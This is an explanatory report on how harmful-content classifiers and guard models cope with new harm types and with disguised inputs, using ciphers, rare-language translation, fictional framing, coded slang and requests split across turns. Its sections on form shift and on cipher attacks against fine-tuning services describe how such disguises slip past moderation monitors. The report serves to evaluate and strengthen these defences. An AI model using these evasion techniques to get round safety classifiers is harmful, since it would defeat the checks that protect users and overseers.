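# Distribution shift in harmful-content classifiers: new types of harm and transformed inputs

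## What does a harmful-content classifier do, and what is distribution shift?

A harmful-content classifier reads a prompt sent to a language model, or the model's response, and decides whether the text breaks a content policy, which is a set of written rules that say which content counts as harmful. Companies put these classifiers around their chatbots because training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. To build most classifiers, developers collect example texts, label each one harmful or harmless, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. The resulting classifier can do very well on texts like the examples and badly on others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives later.

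An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the response, which helps when the model has failed to refuse. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first classifier of this sort, treats checking prompts and checking responses as separate tasks, since users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. In its example, a question about how to buy a tiger passes, but an answer that recommends stealing one from a zoo does not. A classifier can also use the model's activations instead of text. Activations are the arrays of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

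### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to classify harmful content. Llama Guard is based on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and Inan and colleagues annotated 13,997 prompts and responses to train and test it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some of them synthetic, for guard models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a compact text encoder as competitive with guard models 23 to 90 times its size.

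A generalist classifier is a general-purpose language model that is asked whether a text is harmful. It needs no extra training, but every check requires a full call to a large model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including generalists such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as specialised classifiers. On plainly worded material, the best systems of both kinds caught 93 to 96% of harmful texts, with no significant difference between them, and the typical specialised system ran about five times faster.

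A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest version uses the activations from one middle layer, which form one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). It multiplies each vector by learned weights to get a number, then averages the numbers over the prompt. This adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its best probes roughly matched prompted Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also tested a combined system, in which the probe decided the clear cases and a language model decided the doubtful ones. This system missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model on under a tenth of inputs. Google has since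 put probes of this kind into Gemini.

### Policies, scores and thresholds

Inan and colleagues distinguish a policy's taxonomy from its guidelines. The taxonomy lists the types of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. The guidelines define what is allowed and forbidden within each type. For example, a policy may allow discussion of a crime but forbid help in planning one.

There is no standard taxonomy of harm types. Llama Guard began with six. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Llama Guard's third version has 14 and Google's ShieldGemma has four. Waibl and colleagues defined 11 for their benchmark. Whether a harm type is "new" therefore depends on which taxonomy one starts from. For example, Qwen3Guard has a separate category for privacy violations, but ShieldGemma doesn't. Qwen3Guard's nine categories also include "jailbreak", meaning an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions.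 Unlike the other eight, this category describes how a user makes a request rather than what they request.

Older moderation tools were trained on one fixed taxonomy, so adding a category meant labelling new data and retraining. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes many guard models for the same limitation. Llama Guard is designed to avoid it by taking the policy as part of its input. To teach the model to follow whatever policy it receives, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy in some training examples and changed those examples' labels to "safe".

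Most classifiers score an input before deciding whether to flag it. Llama Guard's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. A probe's score is its average, mapped to a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Generalist classifiers often return only a yes or a no, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

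### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that a test set holds 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and that a classifier with a fixed threshold gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 45 / 900 = 5%. A report needs both rates because a classifier that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

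F1 combines the detection rate (called recall in this context) with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. Precision here is 80 / 125 = 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier's scores separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, without requiring a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The table above isn't enough to calculate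 an AUROC because it records only verdicts, not scores.

Inan and colleagues report a related metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It summarises how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises. A perfect score is again 1.

### When the test data differ from the training data

The training distribution is the source, real or hypothetical, of the training examples. It has a certain mix of subjects, writing styles, lengths and labels. An in-distribution test draws its examples from the same source, usually by shuffling a dataset and setting part of it aside. Inan and colleagues did this for Llama Guard, randomly assigning three quarters of their data to training and one quarter to testing. The classifier reached an AUPRC of 0.945 on the test prompts. However, only 89 of the 13,997 prompts concerned self-harm, so a random quarter would contain about 22 of them,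 and missing them all would hardly change the overall score.

On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real conversations with chatbots, the same model's AUPRC was 0.626. Several things had changed at once, including the source of the prompts and the definition of toxicity that annotators used.

The standard terms for analyzing such changes come from statistics. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of the input x and its label y differs between training and test (P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y)). This report uses "distribution shift" to mean the same thing. An earlier collection, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), has the same definition and illustrates it with a spam filter that fails on spam that differs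 in form from the spam it was built on.

The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is how likely each label is for that input. It also factors as P(x | y) × P(y). Each of the three textbook kinds of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other unchanged.

**Covariate shift** occurs when the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its label does not: P(x) differs while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a filter trained on short prompts may later be used on whole documents, although the policy is the same at any length. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. In his chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey argues that covariate shift would not harm a model that had captured the true rule everywhere. It does harm when the model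 has learned something that agrees with the rule only on the training data. To guard against one version of this, the Qwen Team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure, such as "How to make a cake", so that the model would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of harm.

In **label shift**, the class proportions, P(y), change, but the distribution of texts within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift. It happens when a classifier is trained on a half-harmful dataset and then used on ordinary traffic. Llama Guard's prompts were about 48% harmful, presumably a far larger share than a general-purpose chatbot receives. Suppose the harmful share for the classifier in the table falls from 10% to 1%, so that 100 harmful prompts arrive with 9,900 harmless ones. The detection rate is still 80% and the false-positive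 rate still 5%, but false alarms rise from 45 to 495 and F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.24. Class proportions in the training data also affect how a classifier labels borderline cases. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the model became more permissive and moved some borderline test prompts from unsafe to safe.

In **concept shift**, the rule changes, so P(y | x) differs while P(x) stays the same. If a forum bans talk of cryptocurrencies that it used to allow, the question "Which coin should I buy?" becomes a violation even though its text is the same. An administrator can give the new rule to a classifier that takes its policy as input, without retraining it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) illustrates this with Llama Guard and a ban on discussing cryptocurrencies.

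Concept shift also occurs between test sets, where it is easy to mistake for a weakness of the classifier. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies disagree. Its strict mode counts these as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe. On the prompts in Aegis, a public test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, loose mode does better, at 81.3 against 68.8 in strict mode. Within each comparison, the model and the texts are the same, and only the line between safe and unsafe differs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this model an average of 90.0 over seven English sets of prompts, but uses the better mode for each set. If either mode is used throughout, the report's figures average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard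 model, in the same comparison.

Moderation does not fit neatly into these definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate covariate shift with problems where the input determines the label, and label shift with problems where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. An annotator derives the label from the text, but a user's harmful purpose also shapes the text, so moderation can be seen as either kind of problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also point out that people trying to evade a classifier, such as spammers, can cause any kind of shift. They consider the problem currently impossible to solve when both factors change together.

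For harmful-content classifiers there is a further difficulty, which the three terms do not touch. Imagine a classifier whose developers trained it on fraud and harassment, all in plain English, under a policy that also forbids trade in protected animals. Two test inputs arrive:

- a polite question, in plain English, about selling a protected parrot;
- a request for help with a fraud, much like hundreds in the training data, which a letter-substitution cipher has turned into apparent gibberish.

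The policy always forbade both, so both count as covariate shift, but the parrot question is unfamiliar in what it asks for (content shift), while the ciphered request is unfamiliar only in how it is written (form shift). A figure labelled "out-of-distribution accuracy" usually pools the two. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) describe the same habit in research on detecting unfamiliar images and tabular data. The detectors they tested were good at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but gave heavily overlapping scores to corrupted pictures of known objects and pictures of new objects. Some moderation benchmarks avoid this pooling. Waibl and colleagues, for example, keep plain and disguised requests in separate datasets. If a test pools 100 harmful inputs of each type, a classifier that flags every parrot question and no ciphered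 request scores 50%, and so does one that flags every ciphered request and no parrot question.

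## How does a new type of harm differ from a known harm in a new form?

Suppose that a user starts from a base request s, the plain version of what they want. The request has a harm type c(s), such as fraud, or none if it is harmless. The user then applies a transformation t, which changes how the request is written but not what it asks for, and the classifier receives the text

x = t(s)

If the user writes plainly, t changes nothing and x = s. The label L(s) is 1 if the policy forbids the request and 0 if it doesn't. The label depends only on s, so every transformed version of a request has the same label as the original.

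Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, use nearly this model to generate training data for a guard model at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. They take labeled plain requests, apply one or more rewriting rules in sequence, and give each result the original request's label. They also sort the guard model's failures the same way, into "novel in form" and "novel in content". The first group includes role-play framing and rewriting in classical Chinese. The second includes help with gambling, which reads like ordinary text and which the guard model let through until a bank complained.

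Now let C be the set of harm types in a classifier's training data and T the set of transformations, with plain writing as one member of T. Under content shift, the harm type c(s) is missing from C while t belongs to T. Under form shift, t is missing from T while c(s) belongs to C. Crossing the two gives four cells, shown here for the classifier from the parrot example, which learned from plain-English fraud and harassment:

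| | Transformation in the training data | Transformation missing from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm type in the training data** | A plain request for help with fraud (no shift) | The same fraud request in a cipher (form shift) |
| **Harm type missing from the training data** | A plain question about selling a protected parrot (content shift) | The parrot question in a cipher (both shifts) |

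The ciphered parrot question has both an unfamiliar subject and an unfamiliar form. Either alone can cause a miss, so a tester who sees a miss in that cell needs results from the other cells to identify the cause.

A combination of harm type and disguise can be new even if the training data includes each separately. For example, the data might contain ciphered fraud and plain harassment but no ciphered harassment. Ming and colleagues avoid this by requiring the training batch for each new disguise to cover all ten of their harm types. Otherwise, the guard model could learn to associate the disguise with only a few of them.

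The table covers only harmful inputs, but measuring the false-positive rate also requires matching harmless ones. For form shift, these are harmless requests under the same transformation. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies every transformation to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a classifier cannot infer the label from the transformation. For content shift, the matching inputs are harmless requests on the same subject. Ming and colleagues match requests for help with gambling to requests for material that discourages it, because a guard model could distinguish gambling requests from unrelated harmless text by recognising the topic alone.

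### Semantic and background shift

Research on detecting unfamiliar text has a similar pair of terms. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, assume that any representation φ(x) of a text splits into two independent parts:

φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

Semantic features φ_s vary with the label (p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)), while background features φ_b do not (p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b)). A semantic shift is a change driven by φ_s, and a background shift is a change driven by φ_b. For a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, going from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "beautifully" still signals praise. A semantic shift occurs when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, which belongs to none of its existing classes.

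Arora and colleagues note that the two shifts often occur together, and they classify a dataset by whichever is more prominent. When a benchmark mixes the shifts, it can be hard to tell which one a method detects better. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) report that their new method for spotting unfamiliar texts did very well on benchmarks that contained both shifts. When they tested it on data where one shift dominated, it improved on the older method mainly for background shift. On film reviews from an unfamiliar source, a background shift, its AUROC was 97.6 (out of 100), against 69.9 for the older method. On news from unseen categories, a semantic shift, it was 83.8 against 83.4.

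Content shift corresponds only loosely to semantic shift, and form shift only loosely to background shift. To produce a semantic shift, Arora and colleagues trained a model on the five most frequent categories in a news dataset and tested it on the other 36. None of the model's five labels fit these articles, so its only useful response was to flag them as unfamiliar. Jaziri and colleagues also define semantic shift by labels that were absent from training. A question about selling a protected parrot, by contrast, still belongs to the class "harmful", which the classifier was trained on, so a test can check whether the classifier labels it correctly.

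A closer analogy is the image benchmark in *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020). It groups existing image classes into broader ones, splits the classes in each group at random, and uses one half for training and the other for testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The task stays the same while the subtypes change, as happens with a harmful-content classifier when a new type of harm appears. The accuracy of standard image classifiers of the time fell by more than 30% in most cases, while that of human annotators fell only slightly.

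"Harmful" may be harder to extend to new subtypes than "dog", however. Santurkar and colleagues rejected groupings such as "covering", which puts umbrellas with roofs, because the members share a function and not an appearance. Fraud and the parrot trade are similarly linked by a policy that forbids both. The human annotators in *BREEDS* could place new subtypes correctly after seeing example images in unnamed groups. Someone who had seen only fraud and harassment, and had not read the policy, probably would not put parrot sales in the same group. If so, a classifier that handles content shift well must rely on something besides its labelled examples, such as the policy text or what its underlying language model learned earlier.

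When a known harm takes a new form, the difficulty is the assumption that background features are independent of the label. People seldom encipher harmless questions, so a ciphered prompt in real traffic is more likely to be harmful than a plain one. A classifier can learn this correlation and treat the cipher itself as harmful, as Waibl and colleagues found with specialised jailbreak detectors that flagged disguised but harmless requests.

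A cipher also removes the words that indicate the label. A ciphered fraud request contains none of the vocabulary that the classifier associates with fraud, whereas a book review still contains words like "beautifully". So a cipher changes both φ_s and φ_b if the shift is measured by its effect on the text. The model x = t(s) avoids this ambiguity by defining shifts by their cause, which is also what a tester controls.

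### Missing coverage and policy change

A "new harm" can be new to the training data or new to the policy. If the policy always prohibited trade in protected animals but the training data contained no examples, L(s) is 1 throughout, and a classifier that passes the parrot question has made a mistake. If the rule was added only last week, L(s) has changed from 0 to 1, which is concept shift. A classifier that still passes the question is applying the old policy correctly, so its error under the new policy shows that it is out of date rather than that it generalises badly.

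Ming and colleagues put both under one heading, since their examples of new content include "newly regulated content". This grouping matters little to a company that repairs its guard model by retraining, because either gap calls for new examples, but it matters more when comparing classifiers. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the Llama Guard family later adopted a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and that training and evaluation both stayed within whichever taxonomy applied. If someone tested the first Llama Guard against the later taxonomy but gave it only its original policy, some of its apparent misses would be content it had not been asked to flag.

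When a classifier receives the policy P along with the text x, however, its input is the pair (x, P), and the mapping from this pair to a label stays the same when an operator edits P. A new rule is then an unfamiliar input, and the classifier is wrong if it ignores it. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, specifies that its guard model may label a risk safe if the active policy does not cover it, but must enforce any rule the operator adds. To teach this, the developers relabelled the same content under edited policies, much as Llama Guard's developers had done, but they added exemptions and widened rules as well as deleting them. On their test with changing rules, the model's accuracy was 74%, against 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

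Even a classifier of this kind can fail on a newly added harm type. It may not recognise the subject, or it may recognise it but still classify it as it did before the rules changed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image classifiers under changing policies, reports that existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow the changed rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) treats adaptation to novel policies as a separate ability and requires models to identify every violated rule instead of giving a single verdict, which gives a tester a better chance of finding the rule the classifier misapplied.

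### Hard cases

The formal model assumes that a transformation changes only the wording, but real disguises can change more than that. Two checks help to decide whether the model fits. The first is whether someone applying the policy would give the transformed text the same label as the base request. The second is whether the transformation has added anything new that needs judging.

A faithful translation into a rare language should pass both checks, because it asks for the same thing as the original, but not every translation is faithful. When Waibl and colleagues translated 720 base requests into languages for which models have little training data, 74 of the translations still failed a quality audit after five attempts. They attribute this to models being less capable in these languages, which is also why the languages can disguise harmful requests. *SingGuard* also warns that translation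 can weaken harmful intent or change the label. It checks each translation against the policy and discards those whose intent no longer matches. Translations that pass such a check are a fair test of form shift. Without the check, a test may record a miss when a classifier doesn't flag garbled text that no longer asks for anything harmful.

Euphemism and coded slang preserve the label for readers who know the code, but the coded phrase often has an innocent meaning too. Imagine that illegal parrot dealers begin calling the birds "green books". "Do you have any green books for sale?" is now a transformed version of a forbidden request, s₁, and also the plain version of a harmless one, s₂:

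t(s₁) = s₂, while L(s₁) = 1 and L(s₂) = 0

A classifier that reads only this sentence cannot label both uses correctly. The slang also changes P(y | x), because the sentence was always harmless before the dealers adopted it. This is form shift if classified by its cause, but for a classifier that sees only the text, it is much like concept shift. A fair test would have to include enough context to determine what the speaker means.

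Whether a fictional frame changes the label depends on what the user wants from the story. If a character needs exactly the instructions that the user was after, the frame changes only the form of the request and the label stays the same. If the user wants a scene in which a crime happens, the request itself has changed, and a policy that forbids the instructions may allow the scene. A frame can also add threats or deception that were absent from the base request, as may happen with scenarios written by a language model, like those in Waibl and colleagues' dataset. A classifier might then flag the text because of the scenario, and the test would wrongly count this as recognising the disguised request. Ming and colleagues supplement inherited labels by checking each generated example against a description of the line between harmful and harmless for that technique, and they regenerate examples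 that fail.

When a request is spread over several turns, the label applies to the whole conversation. Questions about a parrot's diet, its travel cage and its price may together amount to arranging a forbidden sale, although each is harmless alone. For a classifier that reads the full conversation, this is form shift. A classifier that reads one message at a time receives only harmless inputs, so it makes no error by passing them, even though the system as a whole has failed. *SingGuard*'s benchmark similarly includes pairs of an image and a caption that are each harmless but together imply an unsafe purpose. Waibl and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks out of their benchmark.

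Code can be either form or content. A fraud request presented as a programming task is form shift, because the same request could be made in plain English. Malware, by contrast, is content, and Waibl and colleagues include it in a separate harm type. A plain-English request for malware can test an input filter for content shift alone. An output filter has to judge the program itself, which may have no plain-English equivalent, since a policy can allow a description of what a program does but forbid the working program. If the filter's training data contained neither cyberattacks nor code, both shifts occur together and the tester cannot easily separate them.

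Agent traces, which are logs of the steps a language model takes to carry out a task with software tools, fit the formal model least well. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) start with a "safety case", such as an intent to leak protected data, and write it out as a prompt, a response, a conversation, and traces of one or several agents. They call these versions "not arbitrary paraphrases" because each exposes different evidence. A prompt shows what someone wants, but a trace also shows what the agent did. If the agent refused, the trace may well be harmless even though the prompt was harmful. Their training method allows for this by grouping versions only when both the case and the label match.

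Unfamiliar form still seems to explain much of the difficulty with traces. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from ordinary moderation datasets, rewrote them in the different versions, and fine-tuned a guard model of 0.6 billion parameters on these. Its F1 on a benchmark of agent traces in an unfamiliar log format rose by 57 points (out of 100). But they designed the synthetic training traces to cover failures typical of agents, so part of the gain may come from new content.

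Lengthening an input adds content, although the added content may be harmless. If a policy forbids any document that contains a violation, surrounding a forbidden request with pages of harmless text doesn't change the label. Under that policy, the poor results that Kramár and colleagues got when they moved probes from short prompts to long ones are due to a shift in form. If a policy instead judges a document by its main purpose, enough padding could change the label. Other transformations can also make prompts longer, so the effect of length can be mistaken for theirs. Luo and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that used only the length of each prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.62, even in settings where encoding had made the prompts five times longer, so length explained little.

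### Encoded text that the target model cannot read

A user might encipher a fraud request so heavily that the chatbot cannot decode it. The base request is still harmful, but the chatbot cannot give a harmful answer. Researchers disagree about whether such inputs belong in a test.

Waibl and colleagues label requests by whether the intent is harmful, regardless of the outcome. In their view, a classifier should block anything that could be dangerous and does not have to distinguish disguises that work from those that fail. By the same principle, a harmless request keeps its harmless label in any disguise.

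*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) keeps only encodings that the model can use. Its benchmark, CIFR, concerns customers who misuse a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher and then get harmful answers in that cipher. An early version also included two more secure ciphers, but the researchers removed them because the fine-tuned model could not write harmful answers in either. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) similarly limits its safety analysis to the four easiest of the nine encodings it tested, because the analysis assumes that models can extract the meaning. Even so, the models could barely read one of the four. The best of five models scored 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 at recovering its plain text.

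Unlike labels based on outcome, labels based on intent don't have to be redone for every new target model. In Maskey and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on one simple substitution cipher and Mistral Large scored 0.07. Both models date from 2024, and an encoding that one generation of chatbots cannot read may be easy for the next.

The main argument for excluding unreadable encodings is that including several of them would lower a classifier's average score without identifying any request that could have led to harm. If the classifier cannot read the text either, enciphered harmful and harmless requests look the same to it. It will flag roughly equal shares of both, so its AUROC will be close to 0.5, and it could reach a 90% detection rate on that encoding only by also flagging about 90% of the harmless requests.

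Both sides would include an encoding that the target can read and the classifier cannot, since this is the dangerous case. They differ over encodings that the target cannot read. A separate guard model might still read some of these, and its results would then be informative about form shift. But a probe works from the target's own activations, so it has little to detect if the target extracts no meaning from a text.

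Luo and colleagues define three variables that can be used to state the disagreement precisely. H is harmful intent in the base request, W is the presence of a disguise, and Y_m is whether a particular model m produces a harmful answer. H and W describe the prompt, while Y_m also depends on the target model, how it generates text and who judges the answer. A failed attack has H = 1, W = 1 and Y_m = 0.

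They then tested whether a score that measures H also predicts Y_m. They gave Llama 3.1 8B plain and disguised versions of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. A probe-like classifier of the model's attention patterns separated harmful from harmless disguised prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Of the 100 disguised harmful prompts, 27 succeeded. The same score had an AUROC of only 0.22 for separating these 27 from the 73 failures, far below chance, because the classifier tended to score successful attacks as less harmful than failed ones. At a threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, it flagged 42.5% of the failures and 14.8% (four) of the successes. The sample of 27 successes is small, but the reversal also appeared with other target models and with a second judge.

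A classifier can perform well when judged by intent and poorly when judged by outcome, even on the same prompts. The definition of form shift holds the label of the base request fixed, so it uses H, the intent label, and there is no reason in principle to exclude encodings that a target cannot read from a test of form shift. It would help to report results on these encodings separately and note which targets can read them. A claim that a classifier prevents harm needs evidence about Y_m, the outcome.

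### New relative to which training data?

The sets C and T depend on the training set, so the same parrot question can be a content shift for one classifier and routine for another, and its status changes when developers retrain. To search for new harm types, Ming and colleagues convert each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning and compute its average cosine distance from the ten nearest training examples. A conversation counts as novel if this distance is above the 99th percentile of the same measure within the training data. They recompute the cut-off after every update, so a harm type that the guard model has learned no longer counts as novel. The distance doesn't indicate whether a conversation is harmful, so once at least 30 novel conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether the cluster is a new harm type, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

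New types of harm also vary in how novel they are. *SingGuard*'s taxonomy has 8 broad dimensions, divided into 27 categories and more than 80 finer risk types. Leaving out one risk type whose close relatives are in the training data is probably a milder shift than leaving out a whole dimension. Similarly, Santurkar and colleagues could make their image tests easier by grouping only similar classes. Transformations vary in novelty too. Youstra and colleagues hold out some individual ciphers and some whole cipher families. A substitution cipher with a new alphabet is less novel than an encoding that works on a different principle.

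A guard model's labelled examples are only a small part of its training data. The underlying language model was first trained on an enormous amount of text, which very likely included discussion of most harm types and examples of common encodings. Maskey and colleagues conclude that language models can decipher only encodings that occur in this earlier training. They infer this largely from which encodings the models could decipher, because the models' developers do not publish the data. A guard model may therefore decipher a common encoding that appears nowhere in its fine-tuning set. Likewise, a harm type that is "missing from the training data" is usually missing only from the labelled part. For example, the model may have learned a great deal about the parrot trade but never that it is forbidden.

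Outsiders often cannot inspect even a model's labelled training data, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written, private ones. The model that generalised best, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, still did 6.5 points worse on the private prompts. The gap could arise because developers trained on the public prompts or similar ones, or because the new prompts were harder. Keeping the exact test examples out of training solves only part of the problem. *SingGuard*'s developers used only the training portions of datasets that they also used for evaluation, but the model had still been trained on those datasets' harm types and writing styles.

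Test data can be familiar to a model in ways the benchmark's designers did not intend. In an early run of Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, a small model from the company Mistral had a suspiciously high detection rate of 97%. Another Mistral model had generated some of the test prompts. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts, the rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They attribute the advantage to statistical traces that the generating model left in its text, but they did not test for such traces independently.

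New and known inputs are hardest to tell apart when testing a generalist classifier. Its developers seldom disclose its training text or the safety examples they used later, so a tester has no basis for deciding whether an input's type of harm or its form is new to the classifier. The tester can still measure how much a transformation lowers the detection rate by comparing plain and transformed versions of the same requests, but can't tell from this whether the transformation was new to the classifier.

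## How well do classifiers detect types of harm they were not trained on?

A classifier trained on fraud and harassment may still flag the question about the protected parrot, but published results vary widely. One guard model performed almost as well on three of the four harm types that its developers had removed from the training data, while some probes caught only about a fifth of the harmful texts of a given type in an unfamiliar dataset. Few experiments remove a harm type from the training data. Most test a finished classifier on someone else's dataset, which can change the writing style and the policy along with the harm types.

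### Why detection can transfer, and why it may not

Requests for help with different harms often share features. For example, someone planning a fraud and someone planning a burglary may both ask how to avoid getting caught, so a classifier that learned this cue from fraud requests can use it to detect burglary requests. If the underlying language model has already learned that trade in protected parrots is a crime, a classifier that has learned to flag crimes in general may also flag requests about this trade without having been trained on examples of them.

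Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for representations shared across types of harm in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each type of harm, they subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful prompts to get a "harmfulness direction". If every type had the same direction, a probe trained on one type should work on the rest. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other types (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so it only partly overlaps with them.

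A second experiment tested whether the model uses these directions. The researchers gave Qwen2 harmful prompts of the hate, harassment and violence type, asked whether each prompt could cause harm, and shifted the model's activations away from "harmful" along one direction. The model answered "No" for every prompt when the direction came from the same harm type or from adult content, but for only 32% of prompts when it came from political campaigning. Transfer therefore probably depends on which harm types are in the training data and which one is missing, although changing a model's judgment isn't the same task as detecting harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that harm types share a mechanism, but it studies how models write harmful answers, not how classifiers recognise harmful requests.

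A classifier may fail to detect new types of harm because it learned to recognize topics instead of harm. If most training examples about credit cards are fraud, the phrase "credit card" helps the classifier label those examples correctly, but it doesn't help the classifier detect harm that has nothing to do with credit cards.

Hate speech researchers found this problem before guard models existed. In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found that "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in a widely used set of tweets, because of how its creators had collected them. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) put the names of different groups into the same hateful sentence templates, and some classifiers detected attacks on certain groups much more often than on others. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko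 (2022) found that general classifiers detected explicit abuse related to COVID-19, then a new topic, fairly well but missed subtler, implicit abuse. Guard models start from language models that have far more knowledge than these older classifiers, but they can still learn to rely on words that happen to be associated with harm in their training data.

Classifiers can also fail because their fixed list of harm types does not cover a request. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to live rent-free in an abandoned ski lodge without anyone noticing. Aegis classifies this as criminal planning. ShieldGemma does not flag it, and the paper attributes this to ShieldGemma's four harm types, none of which covers such a request. However, letting the question through is not a mistake under ShieldGemma's own list.

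A harm type may also appear in the training data, but only rarely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports results by harm type for a related task, training chat models to refuse harmful requests. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training prompts, and after standard training the models still gave harmful answers to 32.6% of test prompts of that type. Physical harm made up 12.2% of the training prompts, and the models gave harmful answers to 8.3% of those test prompts. Two harm types are too few to establish a trend, and economic harm may simply be harder to recognise. But if rarity does matter, a classifier can perform on a rare harm type much as it would on one missing from its training data.

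### Leaving a harm type out of training

The most direct test of content shift trains the same classifier twice, once on all harm types and once without type c. If D_c is the detection rate on type c, the cost of never having seen it is

cost(c) = D_c (trained on all types) − D_c (trained without c)

The first term is needed because some harm types are hard for any classifier to detect, even one trained on them. A 60% detection rate on an unseen type is a bad result only if training on that type would have raised it, for example to 95%.

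*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small guard model, LEG, without any examples of four risk topics. They picked the topics at random from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of labelled prompts, and compared this model with a version trained on all the examples. The two versions performed about equally well on three of the four topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2% without the training examples.

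The researchers call 62.2% "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, and conclude that LEG has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than individual topics. The three successes support this. The copyright figure is less reassuring because it is an accuracy, not a detection rate, and guessing would give 50% if half of the test prompts on a topic were harmless.

Copyright may have been the exception because a request to reproduce a whole book has few of the usual signs of harm. It may not mention a victim, a weapon or an attempt to hide, and the same polite request would be fine for a book that is out of copyright. If so, detection of parrot sales would probably suffer too. But this explanation is a guess based on one of only four topics, and removing four topics at once still leaves many related ones in the training data.

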